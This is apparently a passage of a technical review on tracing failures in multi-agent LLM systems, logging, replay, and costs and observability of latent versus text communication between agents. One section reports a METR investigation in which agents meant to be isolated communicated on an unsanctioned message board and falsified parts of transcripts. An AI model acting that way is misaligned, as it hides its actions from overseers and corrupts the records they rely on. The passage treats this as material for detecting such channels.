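Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a system to fail. Researchers usually score the two separately. Step-level accuracy is the probability that a method names the step that experts marked as the cause, and agent-level accuracy is the probability that it names the right agent. Suppose a planner wrote steps 1, 3 and 5 of a run, and its mistake was in step 3. A method that names step 5 has the right agent but the wrong step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore describes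 agent-level accuracy as the coarser measure. Knowing the agent may help a developer decide which prompt to examine, but it doesn't show which of the agent's decisions went wrong.

Researchers also disagree about which step is the cause. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose the step at which failure becomes inevitable,

t* = the earliest step t after which every possible continuation fails

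Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*LongRCA Bench*, 2026) choose the earliest step that introduces a decisive error that is never repaired. Their definition and that of Chen and colleagues can give different answers for the same run. Suppose a search agent invents a fact at step 4, and a verifier that should have caught it approves it at step 6. Zhang and colleagues would name step 4, while Chen and colleagues would name step 6, because the run could still have succeeded until then. A developer probably wants both answers, since the search agent and the verifier may both need fixing.

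### How often automated methods succeed

People take so long to read traces that most research tests whether a language model can do it. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, has 184 failed runs from two kinds of agent team. Its traces include what the agents wrote but not the full inputs they received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of these runs, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from the outputs.

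Another benchmark, TraceElephant, was built to measure how much the missing information matters. It contains 220 failures from three systems, with complete inputs, outputs and tool results, as well as metadata such as each agent's instructions and the system's design. The main method for tracing these failures gives GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, tools for searching the outputs and opening the full record of any step. The model also receives the correct answer to the task, or test results if the task is to repair software.

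| Information available | Agent identified | Step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| No inputs or metadata | 54% | 17% |

Without inputs and metadata, the method loses more than two-fifths of its correct answers about steps but less than a fifth of those about agents. This is plausible, because an agent's role often makes it a likely cause of the failure, whereas judging a particular decision requires knowing what information the agent had. The results for replay are less impressive, with a gain of three percentage points, or about six more of the 220 failures traced correctly.

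These figures come from tests that supplied the right answer, which a developer investigating a failure doesn't always know. When Chen and colleagues withheld it, accuracy with full traces fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps.

Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One. The researchers divided its failures into three groups by when the decisive step occurred. Step-level accuracy was 8% in the earliest group, 19% in the middle group and 52% in the latest. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early mistake, such as a poor division of the task, may have no obvious effect until much later. A late mistake is more likely to leave a visible contradiction or error message nearby. The other two systems did not show this pattern, so it may depend on the long cycles of exploration and replanning in Magentic-One.

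### One agent compared with several

TraceElephant includes a single-agent system, SWE-Agent, which allows a rough comparison with teams of agents. SWE-Agent repairs software by calling tools, and Chen and colleagues treat its planning, orchestration and tool-use functions as separate components. Captain-Agent assembles a new team for each task, while Magentic-One always uses the same team.

| System | Failures | Agent or component identified | Step identified | Step identified with replay |
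|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| Magentic-One | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% | 33.0% |
| SWE-Agent | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% | 34.1% |

The teams have a slight advantage with ordinary traces, but the single agent does slightly better on steps with replay. None of these differences means much. SWE-Agent's 63.6% is based on only 44 failures, so its margin of error is about 14 percentage points. The tasks also differ, since SWE-Agent repaired software while the teams answered questions that required web searches, files and calculations. Failing tests may make a mistake easier or harder to locate than a wrong answer does, and the systems differ in how many components could be at fault. The comparison therefore cannot show whether dividing work among agents makes failures easier to trace, but it gives no sign that teams have a large advantage over a single agent whose steps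 are logged just as carefully.

Later benchmarks don't settle the question either. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,140 failures from five sources, but the agents were organised differently for each kind of task. Giving a team and a single agent the same tasks would not be enough, since they might fail on different ones.

*Who&When Pro* suggests a way around this problem. It replayed part of a successful run exactly and then inserted an error, producing 12,326 failures with known causes. Researchers could insert equivalent errors into a single agent's run and a team's run on the same task. However, the inserted errors would have to resemble real ones, and an error in a message between agents may have no close equivalent in a single-agent system.

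### Longer runs and newer models

The failed runs in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark are much longer than those in Who&When, with a median of 145 steps compared with 10. The decisive error typically occurs 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps follow it. When the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read each trace in one go, it identified the step containing the error only 7.6% of the time.

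Zhang and colleagues' own method was right 24.1% of the time with the same model. It uses summaries to find suspicious steps, then retrieves their original text and adds the instructions the agents had received from others, so that the model can judge whether an agent made a mistake or faithfully carried out a bad instruction. The method named the right agent in 51.1% of cases, but always blaming the agent most often at fault in each source would be right in 40.3%.

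Using a stronger model helped less than changing the method. On a sample of 200 failures, with equal numbers from each source, Zhang and colleagues' method found the right step 27% of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol found it only 17% of the time when it read the whole trace at once. Newer models might do better, but these results suggest that failures in a team of agents remain hard to diagnose even when a capable model can read all the messages.

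*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) similarly works backwards from the final answer. It keeps every step by the agent that gave the answer, then looks for earlier steps connected to these by an instruction, a change of speaker, or a distinctive number, name or quotation that appears in both. It follows these connections furthest through the steps of the agent that acted just before the answering agent. For the remaining agents, it keeps only steps directly connected to those already selected. The model receives the selected steps in detail and a brief outline of the rest.

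On Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, this method identified the step that caused the failure in 21.8% of cases with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 23.6% with GLM-5.3-Flash. When Luo and colleagues gave the same models the complete text of every step, with the same instructions, accuracy fell to 17.9% and 19.3%. The complete text contained everything in the selected steps, so the extra material apparently made the important steps harder to identify. The selection can also leave out the step that caused the failure, and the model then cannot identify it.

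The results on Who&When are better. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Luo and colleagues' method found the agent at fault in 69.6% of cases and the step where it went wrong in 46.2%. The best competing method found the step in 44.0%, or about four fewer failures. These runs are shorter, and the model again received the correct answers, so the scores don't show that a developer could expect similar accuracy on a long, unexplained failure.

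### How far experts agree

Experts don't always agree on which agent or step caused a failure, which limits how well a model can match their answers. Before discussing their disagreements, Chen and colleagues' annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people who examined the same long run named the same agent 66.1% of the time but the same step only 40.3% of the time. In 38.1% of cases, the steps they chose were more than 20 apart.

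The low agreement makes the models' scores look only somewhat better. If each person has a probability p of naming the right step, and two people who are wrong rarely choose the same wrong step, they will agree about p² of the time. Agreement of 40.3% would then mean that each person is right about 63% of the time, roughly twice as often as the best methods. This estimate is rough because the two people's mistakes may not be independent.

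A stronger objection, from In and colleagues, is that many failures have no single right answer. Of the steps that at least one of their three experts marked as faulty, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. In one example, a step was a mistake if the analyst expected the agents to search the web first, but not if the analyst would also have accepted starting with code. The researchers therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and ask a model several times to produce a similar ranking. Several models did far better than chance, which the researchers take as evidence that earlier benchmarks understated how well models attribute failures.

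The argument is somewhat convincing, particularly where agents could reasonably have solved a task in several ways. However, their experts marked every step they thought contributed to a failure, without a shared rule for choosing the decisive one. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators such a rule, and they agreed fairly well. A ranking well above chance also doesn't show that a model can find the decisive step. A developer would do better to ask for several suspected steps, with reasons, and test them than to accept the first step that a person or model names.

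### What to log

To test suspected causes later, developers have to record the right information while the system runs. They most often leave out the input to each step. The output shows what an agent decided, but whether that decision was sensible depends on the information the agent had. Chen and colleagues' traces include most of the records in the table, and the bug with the false success message is a good reason to record changes to files as well.

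| What to record | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
| The exact input to each model call, including instructions and earlier messages | What the agent knew when it acted |
| The complete output | What the agent decided and passed on |
| Each tool call, with its arguments, result and status | Whether an error came from outside the team |
| Changes to files and other stored data | Whether an action had the effect that the tool reported |
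| The order, sender and intended recipient of each message | Where an instruction or a value came from |
| Model versions, settings, prompts, tools and program code | What each agent was responsible for, and how to repeat the run |

Developers should save the input exactly as the model received it rather than reconstruct it from earlier messages, because the program that connects the agents may shorten a conversation, leave out a tool result or insert an instruction. A log of only the agents' outputs would not show these changes, even if every message in it were readable.

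Developers can collect these records without rewriting the agents. Chen and colleagues send every model call through a small program that saves the request, forwards it to the model and saves the response. Hutter and Pradel changed between 39 and 42 lines of code to connect their debugger to each of three existing agents. Their approach takes more work for each system, but it can also capture changes to files, which a record of model calls would not include.

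Complete logs can be long because each input may repeat much of the conversation so far, and a model needs a lot of compute to read them. It is therefore better to store everything but show an investigator an outline first, with the full text of any step available on request. Logs may also contain private information. Chen and colleagues suggest replacing sensitive values with hashes, which are codes calculated from the original text. If the same value always produces the same code, an investigator can follow the value from one agent to another without reading it.

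### A failed run from planner to verifier

Zhang and colleagues describe a travel-planning run in which an agent mistook nightly hotel prices for the price of a two-night stay. Later agents corrected a separate error in the budget but not the hotel price, which reached the final plan. A shorter, invented version shows how the records would help trace such an error. A user wants a two-night trip for less than $500, including $200 for transport and activities.

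| Step | Agent | Relevant input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | The user's request | "Find a hotel for two nights." |
| 2 | Searcher | The planner's instruction, then a web page with a price of $180 per night | "The hotel is $180 per night." |
| 3 | Planner | "Hotel: $180. Other costs: $200." | "The trip costs $380." |
| 4 | Verifier | The request, the plan and the searcher's full message | "The plan is within budget." |
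| 5 | Planner | The verifier's approval | The final plan, with a total of $380 |

The hotel actually costs $360, so the trip costs $560. Someone who sees only the outputs will notice that the searcher wrote "per night" at step 2 and that the planner did not use it at step 3. They will probably blame the planner and rewrite its prompt to require careful arithmetic.

The inputs show that the planner never received the words "per night", because the program that passes messages between the agents had shortened the searcher's message. The planner could perhaps have asked whether $180 covered both nights, but telling it to do more careful arithmetic won't restore the missing information. The developer should instead change how the program shortens messages. The fault is in an interface, not in any of the agents, so a benchmark that requires naming an agent has no entirely satisfactory answer.

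The verifier's input matters too, because its output is the same whether or not it received enough information to reject the plan. Here it received the searcher's full message, which was enough. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, step 4 is the decisive step if checking the budget was the verifier's job. If the verifier had received only the shortened price, it could not have spotted the error, and the developer would need to change its input instead of its instructions. Asking the verifier to explain its approval might help, but the explanation might not be faithful.

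The developer has two possible faults to test, the shortened message and the verifier's check. To test the first, they restore "per night" at step 3 and run the system from there. If the planner calculates $560 and looks for a cheaper hotel, the missing words were probably the cause. To test the second, they keep the shortened message and tell the verifier to multiply nightly prices by the number of nights. If it rejects the plan, a better instruction would have stopped the error from reaching the user. Both tests may succeed, in which case the developer can make both repairs.

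### When to replay

Replay is most useful when the trace points to a few steps that could plausibly have caused the failure. If the first error is an obvious crash, reading the error message is quicker. If no step stands out as a likely cause, rerunning the system from every step takes a lot of computation and produces many new traces to read.

Developers have several tools for tracing failures. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes one that lets them pause a team of agents, return it to an earlier point and edit a message before continuing. *DoVer* (2025) automates the process by making a small change, rerunning the system and measuring whether it gets closer to completing the task.

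Chen and colleagues' version starts with up to three steps that may have caused the failure. For each one, a model predicts what the step should have produced without the mistake. The system then replays the run, changes the input at that step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks whether the next three steps improve. The researchers check only three steps because random variation and unrelated problems make the result harder to interpret over more steps. An improvement supports the idea that the step was at fault, but it doesn't show that the repair would make the whole task succeed. Luo and colleagues likewise say they have not yet tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies leads to successful runs.

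Language models often respond differently to the same input, so a developer should also rerun the system without the change. Otherwise, they may credit a repair with a success that would have happened anyway. They also need several reruns to judge whether a failure had become inevitable by a given step. If the system still has a 20% chance of succeeding from that step, ten reruns will all fail about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

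To limit the effect of outside changes, such as an updated search index, the developer should use the saved tool results up to the step under test and call live tools only after it. The replay should run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, so that it doesn't send a second email or make a second payment.

A sandbox also lets an investigator check whether the task was faulty. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that investigates failed runs of software agents by running code and tests. Its best version, with full access to a sandbox, had a kappa of 0.833 (like alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement), close to the agreement between people. But the benefit of running code depended on the model, and weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

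### Channels missing from the log

All these methods depend on the log covering every route by which agents exchange information. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a serious exception. About 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board.

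The messages were text, and investigators who obtained them could learn a good deal about what the agents had done together. But a diagram of the intended system would have shown no connections between these agents. Someone who read one agent's declared inputs and outputs might have credited it with an idea or decision that came from another. A module's connections are limited only if something enforces the limits, and a developer cannot tell from the design alone whether anything does.

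METR's records also lacked a small fraction of the relevant communication, and agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. The investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Developers should keep logs where agents cannot edit them, and record what the machines did separately from what the agents reported. They should also monitor shared files, storage and network services, including those not intended for communication. If an agent's transcript differs from the machine's record, developers should treat the transcript as unreliable until they can explain the difference.

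A developer can also look for undeclared channels between agents by tracing distinctive information. Luo and colleagues' method connects steps that share unusual numbers, names or quotations. A similar search could flag an agent that uses a value found earlier in another agent's records but nowhere in its own inputs. Some matches will be false alarms, because two agents can calculate the same number, and the search will miss information that an agent has paraphrased. A more direct test is to place a random string in one agent's workspace and check whether it appears in the records of an agent that should have no access to it. A match would be strong evidence of an undeclared channel, but finding none would not prove that the agents are isolated.

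## Counting the cost of messages between modules

Even when agents use only their declared channels, readable messages take compute and time, because one model has to write each message and others have to read it. Designers can reduce both by sending fewer or shorter messages, or by passing activations instead of text. Each of these changes affects what an observer can read afterwards.

### Twenty messages of 1,000 tokens

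Suppose four agents take turns writing 20 messages of 1,000 tokens each, and every agent reads the entire conversation before it writes. The second message requires reading 1,000 tokens, the third 2,000 and the last 19,000, so the total is

1,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 190,000 tokens

Most of this is rereading. If each agent keeps a key-value cache, it processes each message only once, so the four agents process at most 4 × 20,000 = 80,000 tokens, including the ones they write. The exact figure is 74,000, because agents don't read messages sent after their last turn. One agent that wrote all 20 messages would process only 20,000 tokens, since whatever it writes is already in its cache. Doubling the conversation to 40 messages would raise the uncached total to 780,000 tokens, but would only double the cached maximum, to 160,000. The team would still process up to four times as many tokens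 as the single agent.

Token counts are a poor guide to time, because a model reads many tokens at once but writes them one by one. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed two small models on one graphics processor. The first took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token message, and the second took 32 milliseconds to read 332 tokens, including that message. Writing was about 170 times slower per token. At that speed, the 20 messages would take about five and a half minutes to write, whether one agent wrote them all or four took turns. Four agents writing at the same time could finish in about 82 seconds, but none could use what the others were writing in the same round.

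If each agent kept its 1,000 tokens private and sent the others only a 100-token summary, the team would process 27,400 tokens instead of 74,000. The other agents would then lack the details, as the planner did in the travel example when it never received the words "per night". An observer can still see those details if the log includes the private text as well as the summaries.

### When a team beats one agent

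In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. They used six benchmarks and nine models from three companies, and gave every design the same tools, prompts and total token budget. In independent teams, agents work alone and a program joins their answers. Agents in decentralised teams debate one another, those in centralised teams report to an orchestrator, and those in hybrid teams do both.

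| Design | Average success | Turns per task | Extra turns | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | none | 667 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 421 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 184 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 173 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 108 |

The last column shows the average budget of 4,800 tokens divided by the number of turns. Kim and colleagues call the extra turns overhead, but because the budget was fixed, teams that took more turns had fewer tokens for each one. A hybrid team had about a sixth as many tokens per turn as the single agent.

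Across all tasks and teams, the average change relative to a single agent was −0.3%, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% with one agent to 63.1% with a centralised team. One agent could study company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% with one agent to between 17.0% and 34.6%, depending on the team. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

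Some teams that divided the work lost less information than single agents. Centralised teams, whose orchestrators could check and combine the results, failed to use something they had already established in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams had more trouble communicating, misreading messages or disagreeing about who should do what in 12.4% of cases.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This reasonable rule of thumb fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work, but the statistical term behind it was only suggestive after the researchers corrected for testing many terms at once. The rule also has exceptions. On common office tasks, a single agent succeeded 62.9% of the time, but a decentralised team reached 66.4%. On command-line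 tasks, a single agent succeeded 34.4% of the time, and a centralised team did worse. The nine models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so stronger ones may pass the threshold on many more tasks.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports a much larger benefit. A team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several Claude Sonnet 4 agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal research test. The team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched them one after another and failed. Running agents and tools in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, although the lead agent still had to wait for the slowest agent it directed.

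The two sets of results are compatible because Anthropic didn't hold token use equal. Its agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly 4 times as many as one agent. On a web-browsing benchmark, token use explained 80% of the variation in performance. Teams seem to be a good way to use more tokens on a task that divides into independent parts. In 2025, Anthropic considered most coding tasks a poor fit for teams because they contain fewer such parts.

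Measuring tokens per agent can make a larger team look efficient even when it uses more tokens in total. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of different sizes on web development and found that tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens kept rising as teams grew. For example, if four agents used 100,000 tokens each and eight used 60,000 each, tokens per agent would fall by 40% but the total would rise from 400,000 to 480,000. The developer pays for the total, and an investigator may have to read all of it after a failure.

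### Passing a cache instead of a message

Because writing the messages takes most of the time, some designers have removed that step. In latent communication, one model passes activations to another, which continues its own computation from them. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of these methods, distinguishes three things a model can pass on: embeddings (the lists of numbers fed to the first layer), hidden states (the outputs of a layer) and key-value caches.

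Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, describe LatentMAS, which uses both hidden states and caches. One version has a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver, all copies of the same model. They work as follows:

1. The planner reads the question and its instructions in the usual way, which produces a hidden state h at the last layer.
2. Instead of choosing a token, the program calculates e = hW and feeds e back into the first layer. The matrix W converts the last layer's outputs into something that resembles a normal input.
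3. The planner repeats this for a set number of steps, with the best results at around 40 to 80. Zou and colleagues call the resulting hidden states latent thoughts.
4. The program copies the planner's cache from every layer and places it before the critic's own. The critic can now attend to the planner's question, instructions and latent thoughts as if it had processed them itself.
5. The critic and refiner do the same in turn, and only the solver writes any text.

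One argument for this design is that activations can hold more information than words. Zou and colleagues assume that each of the d numbers in a hidden state can independently represent the presence, absence or opposite of some meaning. With a vocabulary of V tokens, text would then need at least d × log 3 / log V tokens to express one latent step, or about 377 for Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. This is a limit on capacity under a generous assumption. It doesn't show that the model uses that capacity or that the next agent can.

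Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, medicine and programming. It produced 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than teams that communicated in text, and ran 4 to 4.3 times faster. The gains in accuracy were smaller. Zou and colleagues report average gains of 2.8% for the sequential team and 4.6% for a team of subject specialists, but the differences in their Qwen3 results average only about 1.5 and 0.8 percentage points. Some of the larger gains come from a mathematics competition with 30 problems, where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

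LatentMAS also isn't usually faster than a single agent. On medical exam questions with Qwen3-8B, a single agent took 476 seconds and scored 53.0%, LatentMAS took 928 seconds and scored 75.3%, and a team exchanging text took 1,923 seconds and scored 75.0%. Readable messages therefore roughly doubled the team's running time on this test but made almost no difference to its accuracy.

*Cache-to-Cache* connects two different models that read the same question. A small trained network, the fuser, converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second model's own cache. The designers train only the fuser, which includes a switch for each layer that can block the addition. Fu and colleagues report average accuracy 6.4% to 14.2% higher than the individual models and about 3.1% to 5.4% higher than text communication, with an average speedup of 2.5 times. In the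 timing test with two small models, the complete exchange took 445 milliseconds with caches and 1,596 with text.

*Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) presents three reusable groups of agents, for reviewing an answer, voting on several answers, and planning then executing. Agents in these groups pass on the cache of the text they have generated. Because the receiving agent's instructions come first in the combined cache, the program has to renumber the positions of the sender's tokens. If the instructions are 200 tokens long, the sender's first token moves to position 201. Without this step, one system's score on a programming test dropped from 85.3% to 31.1%.

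The full system used a quarter to a third as many tokens as text teams and cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as a single agent. Average accuracy rose by 16.5 percentage points with Qwen3-8B, but only 6.6 and 6.3 points with two larger models. Some of that gain came from using GPT-5.2 to choose a suitable arrangement of agents for each question, rather than from the caches. With randomly chosen arrangements, scores fell by 5 to 12 points. Jin and colleagues also tested LatentMAS on a 70-billion-parameter model based on Llama and found that its average accuracy was 10.1 points lower than a single agent's.

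### Whether the receiver uses the cache

A team that does better with a relayed cache need not be using its contents. The extra entries might simply put the receiver in a more favourable state. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by replacing the right cache with one from a different question and calculating

pairing effect = accuracy with the right cache − accuracy with a cache from another question

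The substitute has the same format and comes from the same kind of question, so a difference in accuracy must come from its contents. The researchers ran the test on ordinary benchmarks and on questions that the receiver could not answer alone. For these questions, they gave the sender four invented facts, each linking a nonsense name to a nonsense signal word, and asked the receiver which name went with a particular word. They also tested Cache-to-Cache and KVComm, which relays only some of the layers. The receiver was Qwen3-8B in all the results below.

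| System and task | Right cache | Cache from another question |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, private facts | 100% | 11.1% |
| KVComm, private facts | 31.6% | 22.6% |
| Cache-to-Cache, private facts | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| LatentMAS, school mathematics | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| LatentMAS, school science | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| LatentMAS, medical exams | 75.2% | 74.8% |

The test with private facts shows that LatentMAS can transmit information. When the receiver was given the wrong cache, about 64% of its answers matched the facts in that cache, so it scored below the 25% expected by chance. On the ordinary benchmarks, however, using a cache from a different question made no detectable difference overall. For the three sizes of Qwen3 they tested, Cheng and colleagues ruled out an effect of more than 2.8 percentage points from matching the cache to the question. They based that margin on the gain reported by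 Zou and colleagues. The smallest model did show a real advantage of 1.5 points in mathematics with the matching cache. Results for a model from another family were too uncertain to rule out an effect of 2.8 points.

In the medical results, setting every number in the cache to zero reduced accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing the cache with one from another patient's case reduced it by 0.4 points. The receiver apparently needed a normal-looking cache but not the sender's thoughts about the question. A researcher who tried only zeroing the cache would probably conclude that the latent thoughts were essential.

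This is strong evidence that higher benchmark scores don't prove communication. It doesn't show that text would have done better, because Cheng and colleagues didn't run the same test on teams that communicate in text. The Cache-to-Cache result is also narrower than it looks, because both models always read the same prompt during training, so the fuser never had to learn to pass on facts the receiver hadn't seen.

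Other researchers have adopted similar tests. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) replaces messages as they enter the receiver. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that substituting one fact for another in a latent message moved the receiver towards the answer matching the new fact. An observer can therefore test whether a message carries a particular fact without translating the message into words, but has to think of the fact first.

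### What an observer can still record

Anyone who runs both models can save a relayed cache, but it is far larger than text and contains no words. Qwen3-8B stores about 74,000 numbers per token, so the cache for 1,000 tokens is about 147 megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for the text. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describe attempts to shrink what agents send. Like summarizing, shrinking the cache may remove something the receiver needs. In the audit, KVComm sent 11 of 36 layers and had about a tenth of LatentMAS's effect on the private facts.

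How much an observer loses depends mainly on whether the sender wrote anything before passing on its cache.

| What the sender passes on | Example | What an observer can read |
|---|---|---|
| The cache of a prompt | Cache-to-Cache | The prompt |
| The cache of text it generated | Agent Primitives | The prompt and the generated text |
| The cache of latent thoughts | LatentMAS | The prompt, but no text for the thoughts |

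When the cache comes from written text, the developer can log the text too. An auditor can then run the same model on the logged text and check that it produces the same cache, apart from small rounding differences. This check would reveal whether the sender had passed on anything besides the text.

The log has to include everything the sender read, because the cache for a piece of text also reflects what came before it. Fu and colleagues showed this by giving a model some worked examples followed by a question, then deleting the examples' part of the cache. Accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 58.4% when the model had never seen the examples and 63.4% when it could still attend to them. About four-fifths of the benefit had therefore passed into the cache for the question, even though the question's wording was unchanged. A sender that has read a patient's records might likewise write only "book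 an early appointment" and still pass on information about the illness through the cache.

Latent thoughts produce no text to log. An auditor can rerun the planner and get the same activations, but this only confirms that the record of them is accurate. Each latent step also lengthens the hidden path of computation.

Most of the time saved comes from not writing the messages that observers would read. In Fu and colleagues' test, the second model spent only 32 of the exchange's 1,596 milliseconds reading. If the first model still wrote its message and also passed on its cache, the exchange would be at most 2% faster. The benefit would be larger in long conversations, where agents have much more to reread.

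Liu recommends latent messages when agents work closely together, share compatible activations, need to respond quickly and exchange intermediate results that the user doesn't need to see. The last condition is too permissive. A user may have no interest in a planner's notes to a solver until the answer turns out to be wrong, and then those notes are what an investigator most needs.

### Keeping some of the words

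A system can use text for some of its work and activations for the rest. Zou and colleagues tried two such mixtures with Qwen3-8B. The table also gives their results for a single agent and for a team that communicates in text.

| Reasoning and communication | School mathematics | Programming | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, text only | 81.1% | 64.8% | 53.0% |
| Latent reasoning, text messages | 85.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
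| Text reasoning, latent messages | 90.1% | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Text for both | 92.3% | 69.5% | 75.0% |
| Latent for both | 93.8% | 74.6% | 75.3% |

Both mixtures did worse than a team that used only text. But the mixture with text messages was at a disadvantage, because each agent received only the last 128 tokens of the previous agent's output. The results therefore don't rule out a good mixture, but they give no reason to prefer either of these two to text alone.

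*HyLaT* (2026) describes agents that send each other both text and latent tokens. In the second round, each agent's latent tokens attended mostly to those received from the other agent, which suggests that some of the exchange bypassed the text. The latent tokens also clustered by subject, so an observer might be able to tell that a message concerned medicine, but not what it recommended. Because the latent tokens have their own channel, a developer can replace them with those from another question, leave the text alone and measure how much the answers change.

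Another approach is to keep the latent messages and translate them. LatentMAS has a debug mode in which each agent produces its latent thoughts as usual and also writes a text response from the same instructions and the cache it received. The next agent gets only the latent thoughts, so the text is for the observer. In one example, a doll costs as much as three action figures, and a separate clause gives the price of a red car. The refiner's debug text wrongly added the price of a car to the price of the doll, and the solver made the same mistake in its final answer.

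Zou and colleagues checked the debug text for 100 mathematics questions. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases with a correct final answer, and wrong in 18 of the 20 cases with a wrong one. In this sample, 18 of the 21 wrong texts (86%) came with a wrong answer. Wrong answers are much rarer in normal use, where the system gets about 95% of these questions right. At that rate, only about 56% of wrong texts would come with a wrong answer.

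A more basic problem with this evidence is also that the debug text is the model's separate attempt at the same question. It would tend to be right on easy questions and wrong on confusing ones even if it had nothing to do with the latent thoughts. The sentence about the doll is easy to misread, so two independent attempts could make the same mistake. Natural-language autoencoders at least start from the activations, but their descriptions contain many false claims.

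The private facts from Cheng and colleagues' audit would test debug mode better. A tester could give the facts only to the planner and read the critic's debug text. The critic couldn't guess the facts, so if its text contained the correct ones, and different ones when the tester swapped the cache, they must have come from the planner's activations. The tester would also need to put some facts only in the planner's latent steps, because the cache LatentMAS relays includes the planner's prompt, and the critic could copy facts from there.

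## Weighing readable stages against accuracy in speech and driving

Readable messages can reduce accuracy as well as take more tokens and time. Voice assistants and self-driving cars are good examples for seeing how much accuracy is lost, because engineers have built each both as a chain of separate stages and as a single network.

### How a chain loses accuracy

Errors can build up along a chain of stages. If five stages are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 0.95⁵, or 77%, of the time. To reach 95% overall, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time. Without independence, the chain could be right as much as 95% of the time, if all five stages failed on the same difficult cases, or as little as 75%, if no two ever failed on the same case. A later stage can also correct an earlier mistake, as when a language model works out that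 "a stable for two" means a table.

In *End-to-End Voice Intent Recognition for Spontaneous Human-Drone Interaction with Naive Users* (2026), inexperienced people spoke commands to a drone. A text model identified 96% of the commands from manual transcripts. A chain that used Whisper, a speech-recognition program, to produce the transcripts identified 79%. A network that identified commands directly from audio got 93% right.

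A chain also loses whatever its interfaces leave out. Let Y be something the system needs to know, such as whether a caller is annoyed, A the recording of the call, and T the transcript. If the reply R depends on the recording only through the transcript, then

I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; A)

where I measures shared information in bits, as in the leakage score for concept bottlenecks. This is the data-processing inequality. Imagine that half of all callers are annoyed, that everyone says "that's fine" regardless, and that tone of voice always gives the annoyed ones away. The recording reveals one bit about a caller's mood and the transcript reveals none, so a language model that reads only the transcript can do no better than guess. *TASTE2* (2026) lists emotion, intonation and speaking rate among the cues that chains lose in this way.

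Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, calls the difference I(A; Y) − I(T; Y) the acoustic surplus. This surplus is close to zero for tasks such as answering factual questions, where the words are enough. The inequality limits what a chain can do on other tasks, but it doesn't guarantee that a model with access to the recording will use the extra information.

### Voice assistants

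A chained voice assistant transcribes speech, passes the text to a language model, and converts the model's reply back into speech, while a direct model processes the sound itself. Product names can obscure the difference, so *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) classifies a system by what reaches the model that chooses which tools to call. If that model gets only a transcript, the system is a chain, and an observer can read the transcript to see everything the model received about what the caller said.

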